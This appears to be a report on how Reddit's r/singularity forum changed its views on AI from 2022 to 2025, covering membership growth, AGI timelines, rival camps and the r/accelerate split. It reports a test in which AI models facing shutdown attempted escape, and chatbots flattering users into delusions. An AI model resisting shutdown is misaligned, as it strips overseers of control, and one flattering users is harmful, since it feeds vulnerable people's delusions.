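# How Reddit's r/singularity community changed its views on AI, 2022–2025

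## The forum before ChatGPT and how a subreddit's views can change

r/singularity is a forum on the website Reddit about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. It opened on January 29, 2008, according to Know Your Meme's *The Singularity*, an encyclopedia entry on internet culture from around 2012. It has since become one of the largest AI communities online, with about 4 million members by mid-2026 in the count of The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, a directory page.

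The views expressed on r/singularity changed between 2022 and 2025. Members argued over how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) would arrive, whether to speed up or slow down its development, and whether the AI industry was a financial bubble. A convenient dividing line is November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Little evidence survives about the forum before that date beyond its founding date, a later copy of its description, and some threads from November 2022. No survey of the early members has turned up.

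### Life extension, uploading and AI

r/singularity was created in January 2008. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Reddit* lists that as the month when Reddit began letting users create their own forums, called subreddits. The singularity already had a following. According to Know Your Meme, a research organization called the Singularity Institute had existed since 2000 and hosted an online forum. Others mocked the idea. The novelist Ken MacLeod called it "rapture for nerds", and in June 2008 the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker grouped it with domed cities and jet-pack commuting.

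Know Your Meme lists the forum's topics as AI and human enhancement. The interest in enhancement comes from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging and death. In *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Farman (2022) traces much of the movement to cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonics drew in physicists, science fiction writers and, crucially, he thinks, computer scientists. The transhumanist belief that a mind is fundamentally information connects cryonics to computing. If that's right, a computer could in principle hold a mind, and the progress that produces a superhuman AI could also let people live on outside their bodies. The forum's members could therefore treat AI and escaping death as part of the same subject.

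In November 2022, some members of r/singularity saw AI mostly as a means to other things they wanted. In a thread started that month, ryusan8989, who had followed the singularity since 2014, hoped "to one day exist as an uploaded mind". The replies covered GPT-4 (OpenAI's next language model, then unreleased), image generators, headsets, robotaxis, lab-grown meat and quantum computers. In another thread from the same few days, one member said that "full-dive" virtual reality, a simulation as vivid as the real world, was the main appeal for a large number of people there. Another wanted a cure for aging and death and asked when it would come.

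### Kurzweil's argument and his two dates

The forum took its best-known argument from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that the pace of progress rises because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next one. Kurzweil thinks most forecasters mistakenly assume that the current pace will continue.

His model for computing has two assumptions. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. First, *V* is proportional to *W*. Second, knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*, since better computers help people learn faster. Put the two together and the growth rate of *W* is proportional to *W* itself:

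d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which gives *W* = *W*₀e^(*kt*)

That is ordinary exponential growth, and *V* follows the same curve. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, because success attracts money. This makes the multiplier *k* rise over time, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. He checked this against 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. By his figures, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

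Exponential growth usually stops when something runs out, as when rabbits in Australia run out of food. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he thinks a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, and he counts five such paradigms in computing since the 1890 US census, the fifth being the integrated circuit. Much of his argument depends on this pattern continuing. He expects a sixth technology because of the earlier transitions, not because his equations predict one.

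In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil recalls predicting in 1999 that an AI would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could converse by text so well that nobody could tell it from a human. He treats this as the mark of human-level intelligence. He expects the singularity itself in 2045, and pictures it as people merging with AI and multiplying their own intelligence millions of times. He already gave that date in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which set out his full case. Interviewed about the 2024 book on the radio program Science Friday, he kept both dates, though he said the first milestone would probably come early.

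Where does 2045 come from? AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, lays out the arithmetic:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, so it adds at least 10²⁶ computations per second each year. Kurzweil puts all living human brains together at about 10²⁶.
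- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶. The same spending then adds 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the second point. AI Impacts asks, reasonably, why the first wouldn't be disruptive enough. They also find a gap on the software side. Kurzweil agrees that fast hardware isn't sufficient, and expects the missing designs to come from scanning and copying the human brain, but he never shows that this work would finish on the hardware's schedule. So 2045 looks like the output of a calculation, and to a large extent it reflects a choice of threshold. (The image generators and language models that excited members in 2022 had learned from pictures and text. Nobody had scanned a brain to build them.)

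### Optimistic and patient

This argument could plausibly make a forum both hopeful and willing to wait. That link is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured the early members' moods. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as holding that the exponential trend makes the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". Someone who believes that and expects to like the result doesn't need to win elections or persuade regulators, and mainly has to stay alive until 2045.

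Believers can also use the argument to explain away slow years. Kurzweil likes the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, and so on, doubling each time. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about one large field's worth of rice. By the end, he would need fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. A believer can see a long stretch of little apparent progress as the early squares, which is comforting and makes the belief rather hard to dislodge.

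In November 2022 one member recalled that 2045 had until recently "sounded far enough away to be plausible" as a date for AGI. Another had thought at the start of that year that the singularity was thirty or forty years off. The waiting wore on people. In a thread by Singularian2501 about reasons to expect AGI within ten years, a member apologized for snapping at someone and blamed "11 years of dealing with tens of thousands of skeptics".

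Members also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, with predictions in one thread from that month ranging from 2025 to the end of the century or later. One skeptic thought the singularity would not come before their debit card expired in five years. Another member expected the singularity between 2045 and 2055 on current trends but doubted that civilization would survive the lead-up to it, citing the damage that social media algorithms had already done to politics. As far as these threads can show, the forum leaned hopeful before ChatGPT, but it already had skeptics and pessimists.

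### The forum's description of itself

The forum's page on Reddit has a longer statement of purpose, which survives in a copy from about April 2024. One sentence commits the community to the beliefs that superintelligence (an AI far beyond any human mind) will arrive "in the near future" and that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity".

The second half is a little at odds with the first, because calling for deliberate action implies that accelerating returns might not produce a good outcome on their own. The sentence also doesn't specify the action. A member who wanted AI built as fast as possible, to cure diseases sooner, could read it as support, and so could a member who wanted developers to slow down until they knew how to control AI. The four posting rules in the same copy call for on-topic posts, encourage discussion, forbid advertising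 and require respect, but they don't prescribe a view of AI.

It is unclear whether the founders included the caution from the start, because no earlier copy of the description's full text has turned up. But the ideas the forum inherited did include caution. Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to the "promise and peril" of new technology, with sections on existential risks and on protection from unfriendly AI. In 2024 he was still warning that if people fail to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question".

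Neighboring groups had the same two moods. In March 2016, fifty or sixty people attended a transhumanist conference at a British university, where one speaker argued for using technology to phase out suffering and told the young academics in the room that writing journal articles wasn't enough. The program was hopeful and impatient, and driven by distress at how things were. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality where members often discuss AI risk, the darker mood had surfaced in 2010, when a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, banned the topic and wrote that the post had done "actual psychological damage" to some readers. These cases are evidence only about the culture surrounding r/singularity.

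*Cyborg Imaginaries* (Frascaria, Jaramillo-Dent and Latzer, 2026) analyzed 60,327 Reddit comments on human augmentation from 2008 to 2025 and found both hopes of immortality and worries about automation and jobs. The abstract doesn't name the subreddits sampled, so the result can't be treated as a finding about r/singularity.

### How Reddit shapes what a forum seems to think

The front page of r/singularity favors posts that get upvotes, so it can misrepresent what members as a whole believe. Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down, and, according to EncycloReader's entry on Reddit, posts with more upvotes appear nearer the top of their subreddit. People who read every day but never vote don't affect the ranking. A modest majority of those who do vote can fill most of the front page, because their votes push the posts they like above the ones the minority prefers.

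In ryusan8989's thread, the reply naming GPT-4 as the biggest thing coming in 2023 had 102 points. A reply that 2023 would be much like 2022 for the average person had 24. A hurried reader would meet the first and quite possibly miss the second. (The gap needn't mean that members disagreed with the second reply. Comments that arrive early tend to collect more votes.)

A subreddit's moderators are unpaid volunteers who write its rules, remove posts and ban members. When they remove one side's posts or ban the people who write them, the remaining discussion makes members seem more united than they are. Readers usually can't tell, because removed posts no longer appear in the subreddit's list of posts.

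Members who dislike the votes or the moderators can leave, and one person can start a rival forum in a few minutes. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* lists forums resembling r/singularity, including one with 125 members whose description opens "No decels or neutrals allowed". ("Decel", from "decelerationist", is a dismissive word for anyone who wants AI slowed.) The better-known r/accelerate also came out of a split. Such splits change the old forum too, because the people who leave stop voting there.

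### Composition change and opinion change

A forum's views can shift because different people are posting and voting (a composition change) or because the same people have changed their minds (an opinion change).

Suppose a forum has 100 members, of whom 70 are optimists about AI and 30 are skeptics. Everyone upvotes posts they agree with and downvotes the rest. Then 200 newcomers arrive, of whom 60 are optimists and 140 are skeptics. Later, 60 optimists get fed up and leave for a rival forum.

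| | Optimists | Skeptics | Optimists' share | Net score of a skeptical post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 | 30 | 70% | −40 |
| After the newcomers join | 130 | 170 | 43% | +40 |
| After 60 optimists leave | 70 | 170 | 29% | +100 |

The kind of post that once sank now goes to the top, even though nobody in the example has changed their mind. A change in opinion could produce nearly the same front page. If no newcomers had come and 27 of the original 70 optimists had stopped being optimistic, the optimists' share would also have dropped to 43%.

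Following the same accounts over several years, to see whether their own posts change, would help separate changes of opinion from changes in membership. Vote totals can't do this, and neither can a longtime member's complaint that the subreddit has turned gloomy. Without that tracking, the evidence is a few members' comments. The members who said in November 2022 that they had recently brought their dates forward had changed their own views before ChatGPT was released. There is a hint of changing membership from early 2023, when PhilosophusFuturum noted that a critic of transhumanism had first made his account to complain about AI art, and guessed that this had brought him to the subject.

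The two processes can also reinforce each other. Newcomers may persuade some old members, which is opinion change. Other old members, tired of downvotes, may stop posting. This is composition change, because they no longer contribute to the opinions visible on the forum, even though they still count in the membership figures.

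## How ChatGPT brought new members and shorter timelines

By early 2026, people who had joined r/singularity before ChatGPT came out made up less than 5% of its members. The forum had grown from fewer than 200,000 members around the end of 2022 to about 3.8 million three years later. There is much less evidence on whether the newcomers were more hopeful or more skeptical than the people they joined.

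### From 161,000 members to four million

Nobody seems to have published a continuous record of the forum's size, but several pages give member counts from different times. The earliest is in a list of AI forums that IEMLabs put online in 2022. The next is in *The Best AI Subreddits in 2023*, by a blogger named Kev. The list is undated, but it gives r/ChatGPT only 90,000 members, which suggests it was written in the first weeks after the chatbot's release. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a University of Rochester study of Reddit comments, gives a figure for mid-2023 and also measures the forum's mood.

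| Date | Members | Who gives the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, month unknown | over 161,000 | IEMLabs |
| Soon after ChatGPT's release | 184,000 | Kev |
| Mid-2023 | over 955,000 | Qi and colleagues |
| About April 2024 | 2,264,966 | The forum's own page |
| January 2026 or earlier | 3,809,357 | Notifier |
| About November 2026 | about 4.0 million | The Hive Index |

The second year of growth alone changed much of the forum's membership. The forum had 2,264,966 members in April 2024 and later reached 3,809,357. At least 40% of the later members therefore joined after April 2024, and the share is higher if any of the earlier members had left.

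The Hive Index also estimates that 42,000 people joined in 2021, 1.6 million in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024 and 342,000 in 2025 (the 2022 figure is missing). The influx was therefore mostly over by the end of 2024. If the forum's mood soured during 2025, that year's new subscribers are not a good explanation, though people who subscribed in 2024 and only read at first may have started to post.

A change to Google search probably also helped r/singularity grow, but the subreddit had already grown about fivefold by mid-2023, before the rise in Reddit's overall readership described by Columbia Journalism Review. According to the magazine, Google changed its algorithm to favor forums, and Reddit's readership nearly tripled from 132 million visitors in August 2023 to 346 million in April 2024.

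Other AI forums also grew much more slowly. r/MachineLearning, a technical forum, went from 2.6 million members in Kev's list to 3.0 million in Notifier's count, a rise of about 16% over three years. r/artificial, a general AI forum, started at 172,000, almost the same as r/singularity, and had 1.3 million by July 2026, according to The Hive Index's *6 AI Tools communities on Reddit*. r/singularity grew more than twentyfold. Increased traffic to Reddit as a whole can't explain differences that large. r/MachineLearning may have contributed slightly to r/singularity's growth, since its description directs people there to discuss AGI.

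### Subscribers who never post

Subscribing to a subreddit takes one click, and users who lose interest still count as members until they unsubscribe. People can also usually post without subscribing. According to Social Media Today, one reason Reddit gave for replacing public member counts with figures for visitors and contributions was that "member totals have never fully reflected true engagement".

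Qi and colleagues describe the 955,000 members of mid-2023 as people who "actively engage" in conversations about the singularity, which is surely too generous. Their own sample contains comments from 2,674 authors on the forum, or about 0.3% of that number. (The sample left out a lot of comments, so 0.3% isn't the true participation rate. It would have to be off by a factor of more than a hundred for most members to be talking.)

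This matters for the 5% figure because if a small minority writes nearly everything, a few thousand longtime members could still set the forum's tone despite being hugely outnumbered. They would have more trouble controlling the votes, since voting takes less effort than writing and members who never post can still vote. No one has published a breakdown of r/singularity's posters or voters by when they joined.

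### The mood in the first six months

Qi and colleagues collected 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between November 30, 2022 and June 8, 2023. They searched Reddit for 14 terms, such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "Midjourney", and removed duplicates and posts by bots. Of the comments collected, 6,797 came from r/singularity, a fifth of the total and nearly three times as many as from r/technology, which came second.

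To measure mood, they asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to label each comment positive, neutral or negative. As a check, two researchers labeled 200 random comments by hand. Their labels agreed reasonably well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The model had an F1 score of 0.7 out of 1 against the labels the two researchers settled on. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. That score is good enough to detect a clear lean in a forum with thousands of comments, but not to reliably rank forums with similar results.

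While its membership was growing about fivefold, r/singularity still had more positive comments than negative ones. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones in r/technology, r/Futurology and r/artificial, three large forums that covered much of the same news. The newcomers evidently didn't make r/singularity gloomy straight away.

The study also used software that counts emotional words to compare "tech-centric" forums with others. The tech-centric group, in which r/singularity supplied 44% of the comments, scored higher on both positive and negative emotion. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, told the University of Rochester that the tech community's opinions were "either strongly positive or strongly negative". The scores don't establish this. They could reflect two hostile camps, but they could also reflect people who write more emotionally in general, with the same person thrilled by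 one thing and alarmed by another. The difference in positive emotion was also statistically weak.

A more basic limitation is that the study can't show how views changed over the three years. It starts on the day ChatGPT was released, so it has no earlier mood for comparison, and it pools six months of data, so it would not show a decline between December and June. About three quarters of the members counted by January 2026 joined after the study period ended. Nobody seems to have repeated the study for r/singularity.

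### When members expected AGI

r/singularity has a tradition of yearly threads in which members post their dates for AGI and the singularity. These would be the obvious place to look for shrinking timelines, but no tally of the threads from 2022 to 2025 has turned up, so there is no median date for the forum in any of those years. Picking out striking comments would be a bad substitute, because someone who expects AGI next year has more reason to post than someone who expects it in 2060.

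The surviving evidence is anecdotal. Some members said in November 2022, before ChatGPT, that they had recently shortened their timelines. On the forum's page from about April 2024, one post shared a forecast by the AI commentator David Shapiro, who still expected AGI that year and superintelligence soon after. Another listed expert predictions from 2016 for comparison with what had actually happened. The experts had expected AI to write a high-school history essay that would earn high grades by 2025, and to match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2049. Neither post shows what the average member believed.

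Experts' timelines are much better documented. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a table the group updated until January 2024, includes three surveys that asked AI researchers nearly the same questions. The researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
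| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |

The 50% date moved by one year between the first two surveys and by thirteen years between the second and third. The third took place in October 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If members of r/singularity shortened their timelines in 2023, many people who build these systems did the same.

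Some of the thirteen-year drop in the expert forecast could also come from asking different people. The 2022 survey went to people who had published at two machine learning conferences, while the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals. At most 17% of those invited answered either survey. Still, both surveys went to similar kinds of researchers, and the drop is large.

Predictions on forecasting sites seem to have moved further. Longterm Wiki reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, went from fifty years away in 2020 to a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. These figures are secondhand, and the same page gives the 2023 expert survey's median as 2045 instead of 2047, so they are best treated as approximate. However, a panel of 205 experts polled in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives at all, according to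 AIMultiple.

Comparing any of these forecasts with a Reddit thread is difficult because the definitions vary. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave median dates of 2106 or later for automating every occupation, some fifty years later than for machines outperforming people at every task. Forum members mostly choose their own definition of AGI. The evidence supports the view that timelines generally shortened after ChatGPT, probably including those on r/singularity. It can't establish whether the forum's timelines shortened more than everyone else's, or whether experts were partly catching up with a forum where Kurzweil's date of 2029 had long been familiar.

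### From uploading to product releases

After ChatGPT, talk on r/singularity shifted from a distant transformation toward benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), companies and jobs. The most likely reason is that new models, released every few months, gave members more news to discuss than a singularity in 2045 did. Members could try a model the day it came out, compare its scores with those of its rivals and argue about the company that made it.

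The shift had begun earlier. Members were already upvoting demonstrations of what AI could do when ChatGPT had barely arrived. The most upvoted post in the forum's history, according to Kev's list, was an animation of a boy's life made with an AI image generator.

By about April 2024 the change was clear. The forum's page from that time lists 22 posts from less than a day in chronological order, unfiltered by votes. Nine concern AI companies or well-known people in the industry, including two quotations from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a partnership between OpenAI and the drug maker Moderna, and a rumored GPT-4.5. One covers a technical method for making language models faster. None is about aging or uploading a mind, although one member hoped that AGI would organize their photographs and perhaps let them relive the memories. This is only one day's sample, and another day might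 have looked different.

Jobs are harder to trace. Qi and colleagues sorted their comments with BERTopic, a program that turns each comment into numbers representing its meaning, groups comments with similar numbers, and describes each group by its most distinctive words. Across all 388 forums, the largest topic was whether AI is conscious or intelligent, with 1,488 comments. OpenAI and the AI industry had 1,112, and job automation had 581, with more negative comments than positive. Those totals show that people on Reddit were worrying about work within months of ChatGPT's release, but they don't isolate r/singularity. (The labels also need some caution. "AI in Gaming and Strategy" was the dominant topic on r/wallstreetbets, a forum for stock traders, presumably because traders also talk about plays and winning.)

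After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, members could compare it with its direct predecessor, which they had just been using. The reasoning models of late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, work through a problem at length before answering. They improved most in mathematics and programming, where answers can be scored as right or wrong. Believers in short timelines could now cite rising test scores, where Kurzweil had cited growth in computing power, though skeptics could reply that passing tests is not the same as doing a job. No study has measured how r/singularity's discussions changed after either release.

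*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts from a neighboring forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. It tracked how often each topic came up and fitted trend lines that could change slope only at the dates of twelve major model releases, so the method can't prove that a release caused a change. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to rise soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Meanwhile, the forum came to treat the chatbot as an ordinary product. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use it fell from 61% to 26%, while the share complaining that it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

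Dai and colleagues also point out that people often post about what is new or stirs strong feelings. A topic can fade from a forum because it has become familiar. The members of r/singularity who wanted to live forever in 2022 may have wanted it just as much in 2024, but had nothing new to say about it when there was news from OpenAI to discuss.

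## The camps, the moderation disputes and the split to r/accelerate

Members of r/singularity who hoped to escape death had a personal stake in how fast AI developed, because they might not live to see a cure for aging if it was delayed by ten years. Other members feared that rushing AI development could kill everyone, and others doubted that AGI was coming soon at all. By May 2025, people who wanted a more reliably pro-AI forum could use r/accelerate.

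We found no study of how members of r/singularity argued these positions, and some of the clearest statements of each position come from neighboring forums. Those statements are decent evidence of what the camps believed, but they don't show how many members of r/singularity belonged to each.

### Accelerationists, doomers and skeptics

Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, and their best argument is that people will die waiting for it. A commenter on Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit, thought that millions of people would die if AI were held back. The commenter added that people preoccupied with AI art and copywriting were missing the compounding progress in medicine and science. Another opponent of caution compared it to shooting your child in case the child grows up to kill you.

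"Doomers" (an often dismissive word for people who think advanced AI may well cause a catastrophe) reply that cures are no use if humans go extinct. The description of a subreddit about controlling AI summarizes their reasoning. Nobody knows how to encode human values in a computer, so an AI smarter than people might not care about the same things. If it doesn't care about human well-being, its efforts to gather resources or preserve itself could lead to human extinction, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

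Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the doomers' case at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The usual objection to that case is that it is all theory. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, complained that the book relied on parables and analogies and offered nothing that data could refute.

Doomers have some data showing the kind of behavior their argument predicts. One LessWrong commenter recalled a test in which AI models had a goal, such as optimizing traffic, and then found information that someone would switch them off the next day. By this account, a model tried to escape about 5% of the time when told to pursue its goal "at all costs", and Google's Gemini did so 1% of the time without that instruction. The commenter pointed out that 1% of millions of daily runs is a lot of escape attempts.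 However, the 1% rate can't be applied to all of those runs, since few ordinary conversations include news of an impending shutdown.

Accelerationists also appeal to history. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum summarized their argument as the claim that supporters of new technology have generally been the good guys, and that AI is another such technology. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, contrasts the open-source programmers of the late 1990s and early 2000s, who opposed any restriction on how people used their public code, with some technologists working on AI, who are already reflecting on its harms before its impact is clear. An accelerationist would say that people learn what a technology does by using it, while a doomer would object that they may not survive their mistakes with AI.

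How much risk would justify a delay? About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay then costs 60 million lives. It also saves lives if developers use the year to make extinction less likely, and the two effects balance when the risk falls by

60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

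If a year of safety work would lower the risk by more than that, waiting saves lives on balance, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that an extra year wouldn't reduce it, should prefer speed. Age matters too, because a person with a 4% chance of dying this year who cares only about their own survival would want the risk to fall by four points before agreeing to wait. Two members could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to wait.

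Skeptics doubt that current methods will soon lead to AGI. In about April 2024, a member of r/singularity disputed the argument that AI can't get smarter than humans because it learns from human data. The member answered that intelligence is pattern recognition, and that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, were already superhuman at it. The member argued that a language model should become superhuman too, with enough text, pictures and video.

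This reply is weaker than it looks. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, with a clear winner each time, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. Neither became superhuman by imitating what people write. The skeptics' argument lost much of its force with the reasoning models of late 2024, because developers trained those partly on problems with checkable answers, which lets a model improve on its human examples. (Skeptics also doubted that the industry could ever earn back its spending, which is a separate argument.)

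### Two disagreements in three labels

The three labels conflate whether AGI is near with whether rapid AI development is good. A person can hold any combination of views on these two questions.

| | Expects AGI soon | Expects AGI much later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Wants faster development | An accelerationist who hopes for a cure for aging within years | A skeptic about today's methods who wants more research into better ones |
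| Wants slower development | A doomer who fears a catastrophe within years | A skeptic who objects to AI's present effects on jobs or art |

A doomer and an accelerationist can both expect AGI in 2027 and disagree only about whether to speed up its development. A skeptic may find both equally credulous. The forum's mood is therefore a poor guide to when its members expect AGI. An increase in frightened posts could mean that members have started to expect it sooner.

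The word "decel" describes only a view about how fast AI should be developed. An accelerationist who uses it to dismiss everyone pessimistic about AI is lumping together people who think the technology is too powerful and people who think it isn't powerful enough.

Accelerationists weren't a uniform group either. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, a LessWrong essay, recounts how a satirical account called Beff Jezos inspired people on Twitter to add "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism", to their profiles. It describes them as surprisingly diverse, from founders of small startups to people on the far right. The Lemmy commenter who worried about lost lives thought accelerationists should try to get capital to individuals, and criticized its consolidation in a few hands.

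The quarrel reached the general news in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and he returned within a week. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the media framed this as a fight between accelerationists and effective altruists who wanted to slow progress toward AGI. We found no count of how often members of r/singularity used these labels in any month.

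### The dispute over Kat Woods's memes

In early 2025, members of LessWrong argued about whether memes posted by Kat Woods, an AI safety advocate, were changing the AI subreddits. Woods had appeared in July 2024 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), which covered why and how people might slow AI development. A LessWrong user, just_browsing, complained about her memes on several subreddits in a post called "Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods".

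The post's author agreed with Woods that AI safety was a pressing issue, but complained that the memes weren't funny and seemed designed to persuade people without informing them. The author felt that one meme implied anyone could easily debunk every objection to the idea that AI might cause extinction, when thoughtful people had studied these questions at length and found them hard. The author compared the memes to the campaigns of PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative publicity.

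A commenter called seed defended them, arguing that the goal of AI safety is to keep people from deploying unsafe AI and that making readers smarter is a different project. LessWrong's members expect each other to explain rather than persuade, but Reddit's users never agreed to that. Seed also suggested collecting data on which kinds of advocacy work, which nobody in the dispute had done. *All of just_browsing's Comments + Replies* includes an angrier objection that the author was policing another site's jokes and damaging Woods's reputation for fun. In the same collection, a commenter with a background in animal activism thought PETA had done a great deal of good, since people angry at being judged may still change their minds about how to treat animals.

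No reply from Woods has turned up. She posts on LessWrong as KatWoods, and her list of posts there has nothing between December 20, 2024 and June 30, 2025. None of the later titles, up to September 2025, refers to the dispute. She may have answered in a comment.

Convolutions, another LessWrong commenter, remarked in passing that r/singularity was "much more safety-pilled compared to six months ago", meaning that more of its members seemed persuaded that AI risk mattered. The commenter attributed this to a change of opinion, saying that even traditionally accelerationist communities had looked at the facts. Convolutions welcomed the change and thought the post could only divide communities that were starting to come together.

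The post's author explained this differently. The subreddits had felt different six or more months earlier, and were growing more alike, partly because of prolific posters such as Woods. High vote totals didn't prove that the memes were winning people over, because users who disliked them might leave, and those who stayed would upvote. This is a fairly extreme composition change, since one energetic person can supply a noticeable share of what a forum's readers see. The author had tried downvoting and found it futile.

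Neither had counted anything. The author admitted not knowing how to see a subreddit's front page from an earlier date. The commenter who found r/singularity more safety-minded had written only three comments on LessWrong, and also suspected, based only on a "vibe", that bots were behind the whole affair. Their accounts are slightly more credible because one liked the change and the other didn't, so they were unlikely to share a bias about whether it had happened. But they were commenting on the same post, so they weren't fully independent witnesses.

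Occasional copies of old r/singularity pages exist. One from about April 2024 shows 22 posts, none of which called for slowing AI down. Two favored laws to protect personal data, one for brain data and one for conversations with AI. Another asked whether "luddites" would stop being angry about AI art if artists received royalties. This fits the commenter's memory of a forum that cared less about safety in 2024. But the copy covers only one day, a few months before the period the commenter had in mind, and no comparable page from early 2025 has turned up.

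### The founding of r/accelerate

Some enthusiasts evidently disliked the way r/singularity was going. According to Latin Times (2025), the founders of r/accelerate set it up as a pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative to more skeptical forums such as r/singularity and r/futurology. This is the best available account of their reasons. No founding date or announcement has turned up, but the forum existed by May 2025.

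"Skeptical" is ambiguous here, since the founders may have been tired of people who thought AGI was hype or of people who thought it was dangerous. They may have meant the second group, which would have been more noticeable if r/singularity had become more safety-minded by early 2025, but this is a guess without the founders' own words.

It is unclear whether the moderators of r/singularity drove out the users who left for r/accelerate. No documented dispute has turned up, whether in a complaint identifying removed posts, a list of banned accounts, or a statement by the moderators defending themselves. The 2024 posting rules didn't prescribe a view of AI, although a rule as vague as "be respectful" leaves moderators plenty of discretion.

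The founders could also have been annoyed that moderators did too little. An accelerationist who kept losing votes to newcomers might have wanted the moderators to remove posts by decels, which a forum open to all views would not do. The 125-member forum in Notifier's directory has a similar complaint in its description, which says that r/singularity, r/technology, r/futurology and r/artificial had become overpopulated, presumably with the kinds of people the forum bars. This complaint is about other members, not moderators. The wording is so close to Latin Times' account of r/accelerate that the two probably have a common origin. But the small forum is surely not r/accelerate, because r/accelerate's moderators had banned over 100 people for a single reason by May 2025.

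The size of r/accelerate is uncertain too. Notifier's directory also lists a forum of 30,911 members that excludes Luddites (people who oppose new technology), decels and opponents of AI. The description fits r/accelerate well, but the directory omits forum names, and no other source connects the two. If the entry is for r/accelerate, r/singularity had more than a hundred times as many members, so the accelerationists' departure can't have changed its membership much. It could still have changed the front page if they had been unusually active posters and voters.

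### The case for keeping opponents out

A rule that excludes opponents of AI is defensible because it lets people who share a premise discuss what follows from it. Someone who wants to talk about how to live for five hundred years, or which diseases AI might cure first, doesn't want every thread to return to whether AI will kill everyone or whether chatbots are a fad. The excluded people also lose little, because they can still make their case in r/singularity and much larger forums.

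Excluding opponents has a drawback, because they are often the people most motivated to find mistakes. If a member posts a misleading chart suggesting that AGI will arrive next year, accelerationists may not look closely because they would like it to be true, while a skeptic would check the axes. A rule against people who want AI slowed needn't exclude skeptics, since a person can doubt a forecast and still want faster progress. But a moderator has to decide from a few comments whether someone is hostile or just unconvinced, and members who can't tell what is allowed may keep their doubts to themselves.

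Agreement among the remaining members is then poor evidence that they are right. The damage is smaller if members also read forums with other views, which Reddit makes easy. Nobody seems to have measured how many r/accelerate members do this.

### The bans over chatbot delusions

In May 2025, the moderators of r/accelerate announced that they had been quietly banning people who were, if anything, too enthusiastic. According to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, these users believed that they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. A moderator gave the total as "over 100" and reported an uptick that month. (Latin Times places all of the bans in "recent weeks", but the moderator's words leave room for some of them to be older.)

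The moderator blamed the chatbots as well as the users, calling large language models "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). The moderators described a cycle in which a user proposes a grand idea, the chatbot praises and elaborates on it, and the user takes the elaboration as confirmation and comes back with something grander. Many of the banned users claimed to have unlocked spiritual truths or developed "recursive AI". Latin Times reports that the forum called them "Neural Howlround" posters, after a self-published paper about feedback loops in AI.

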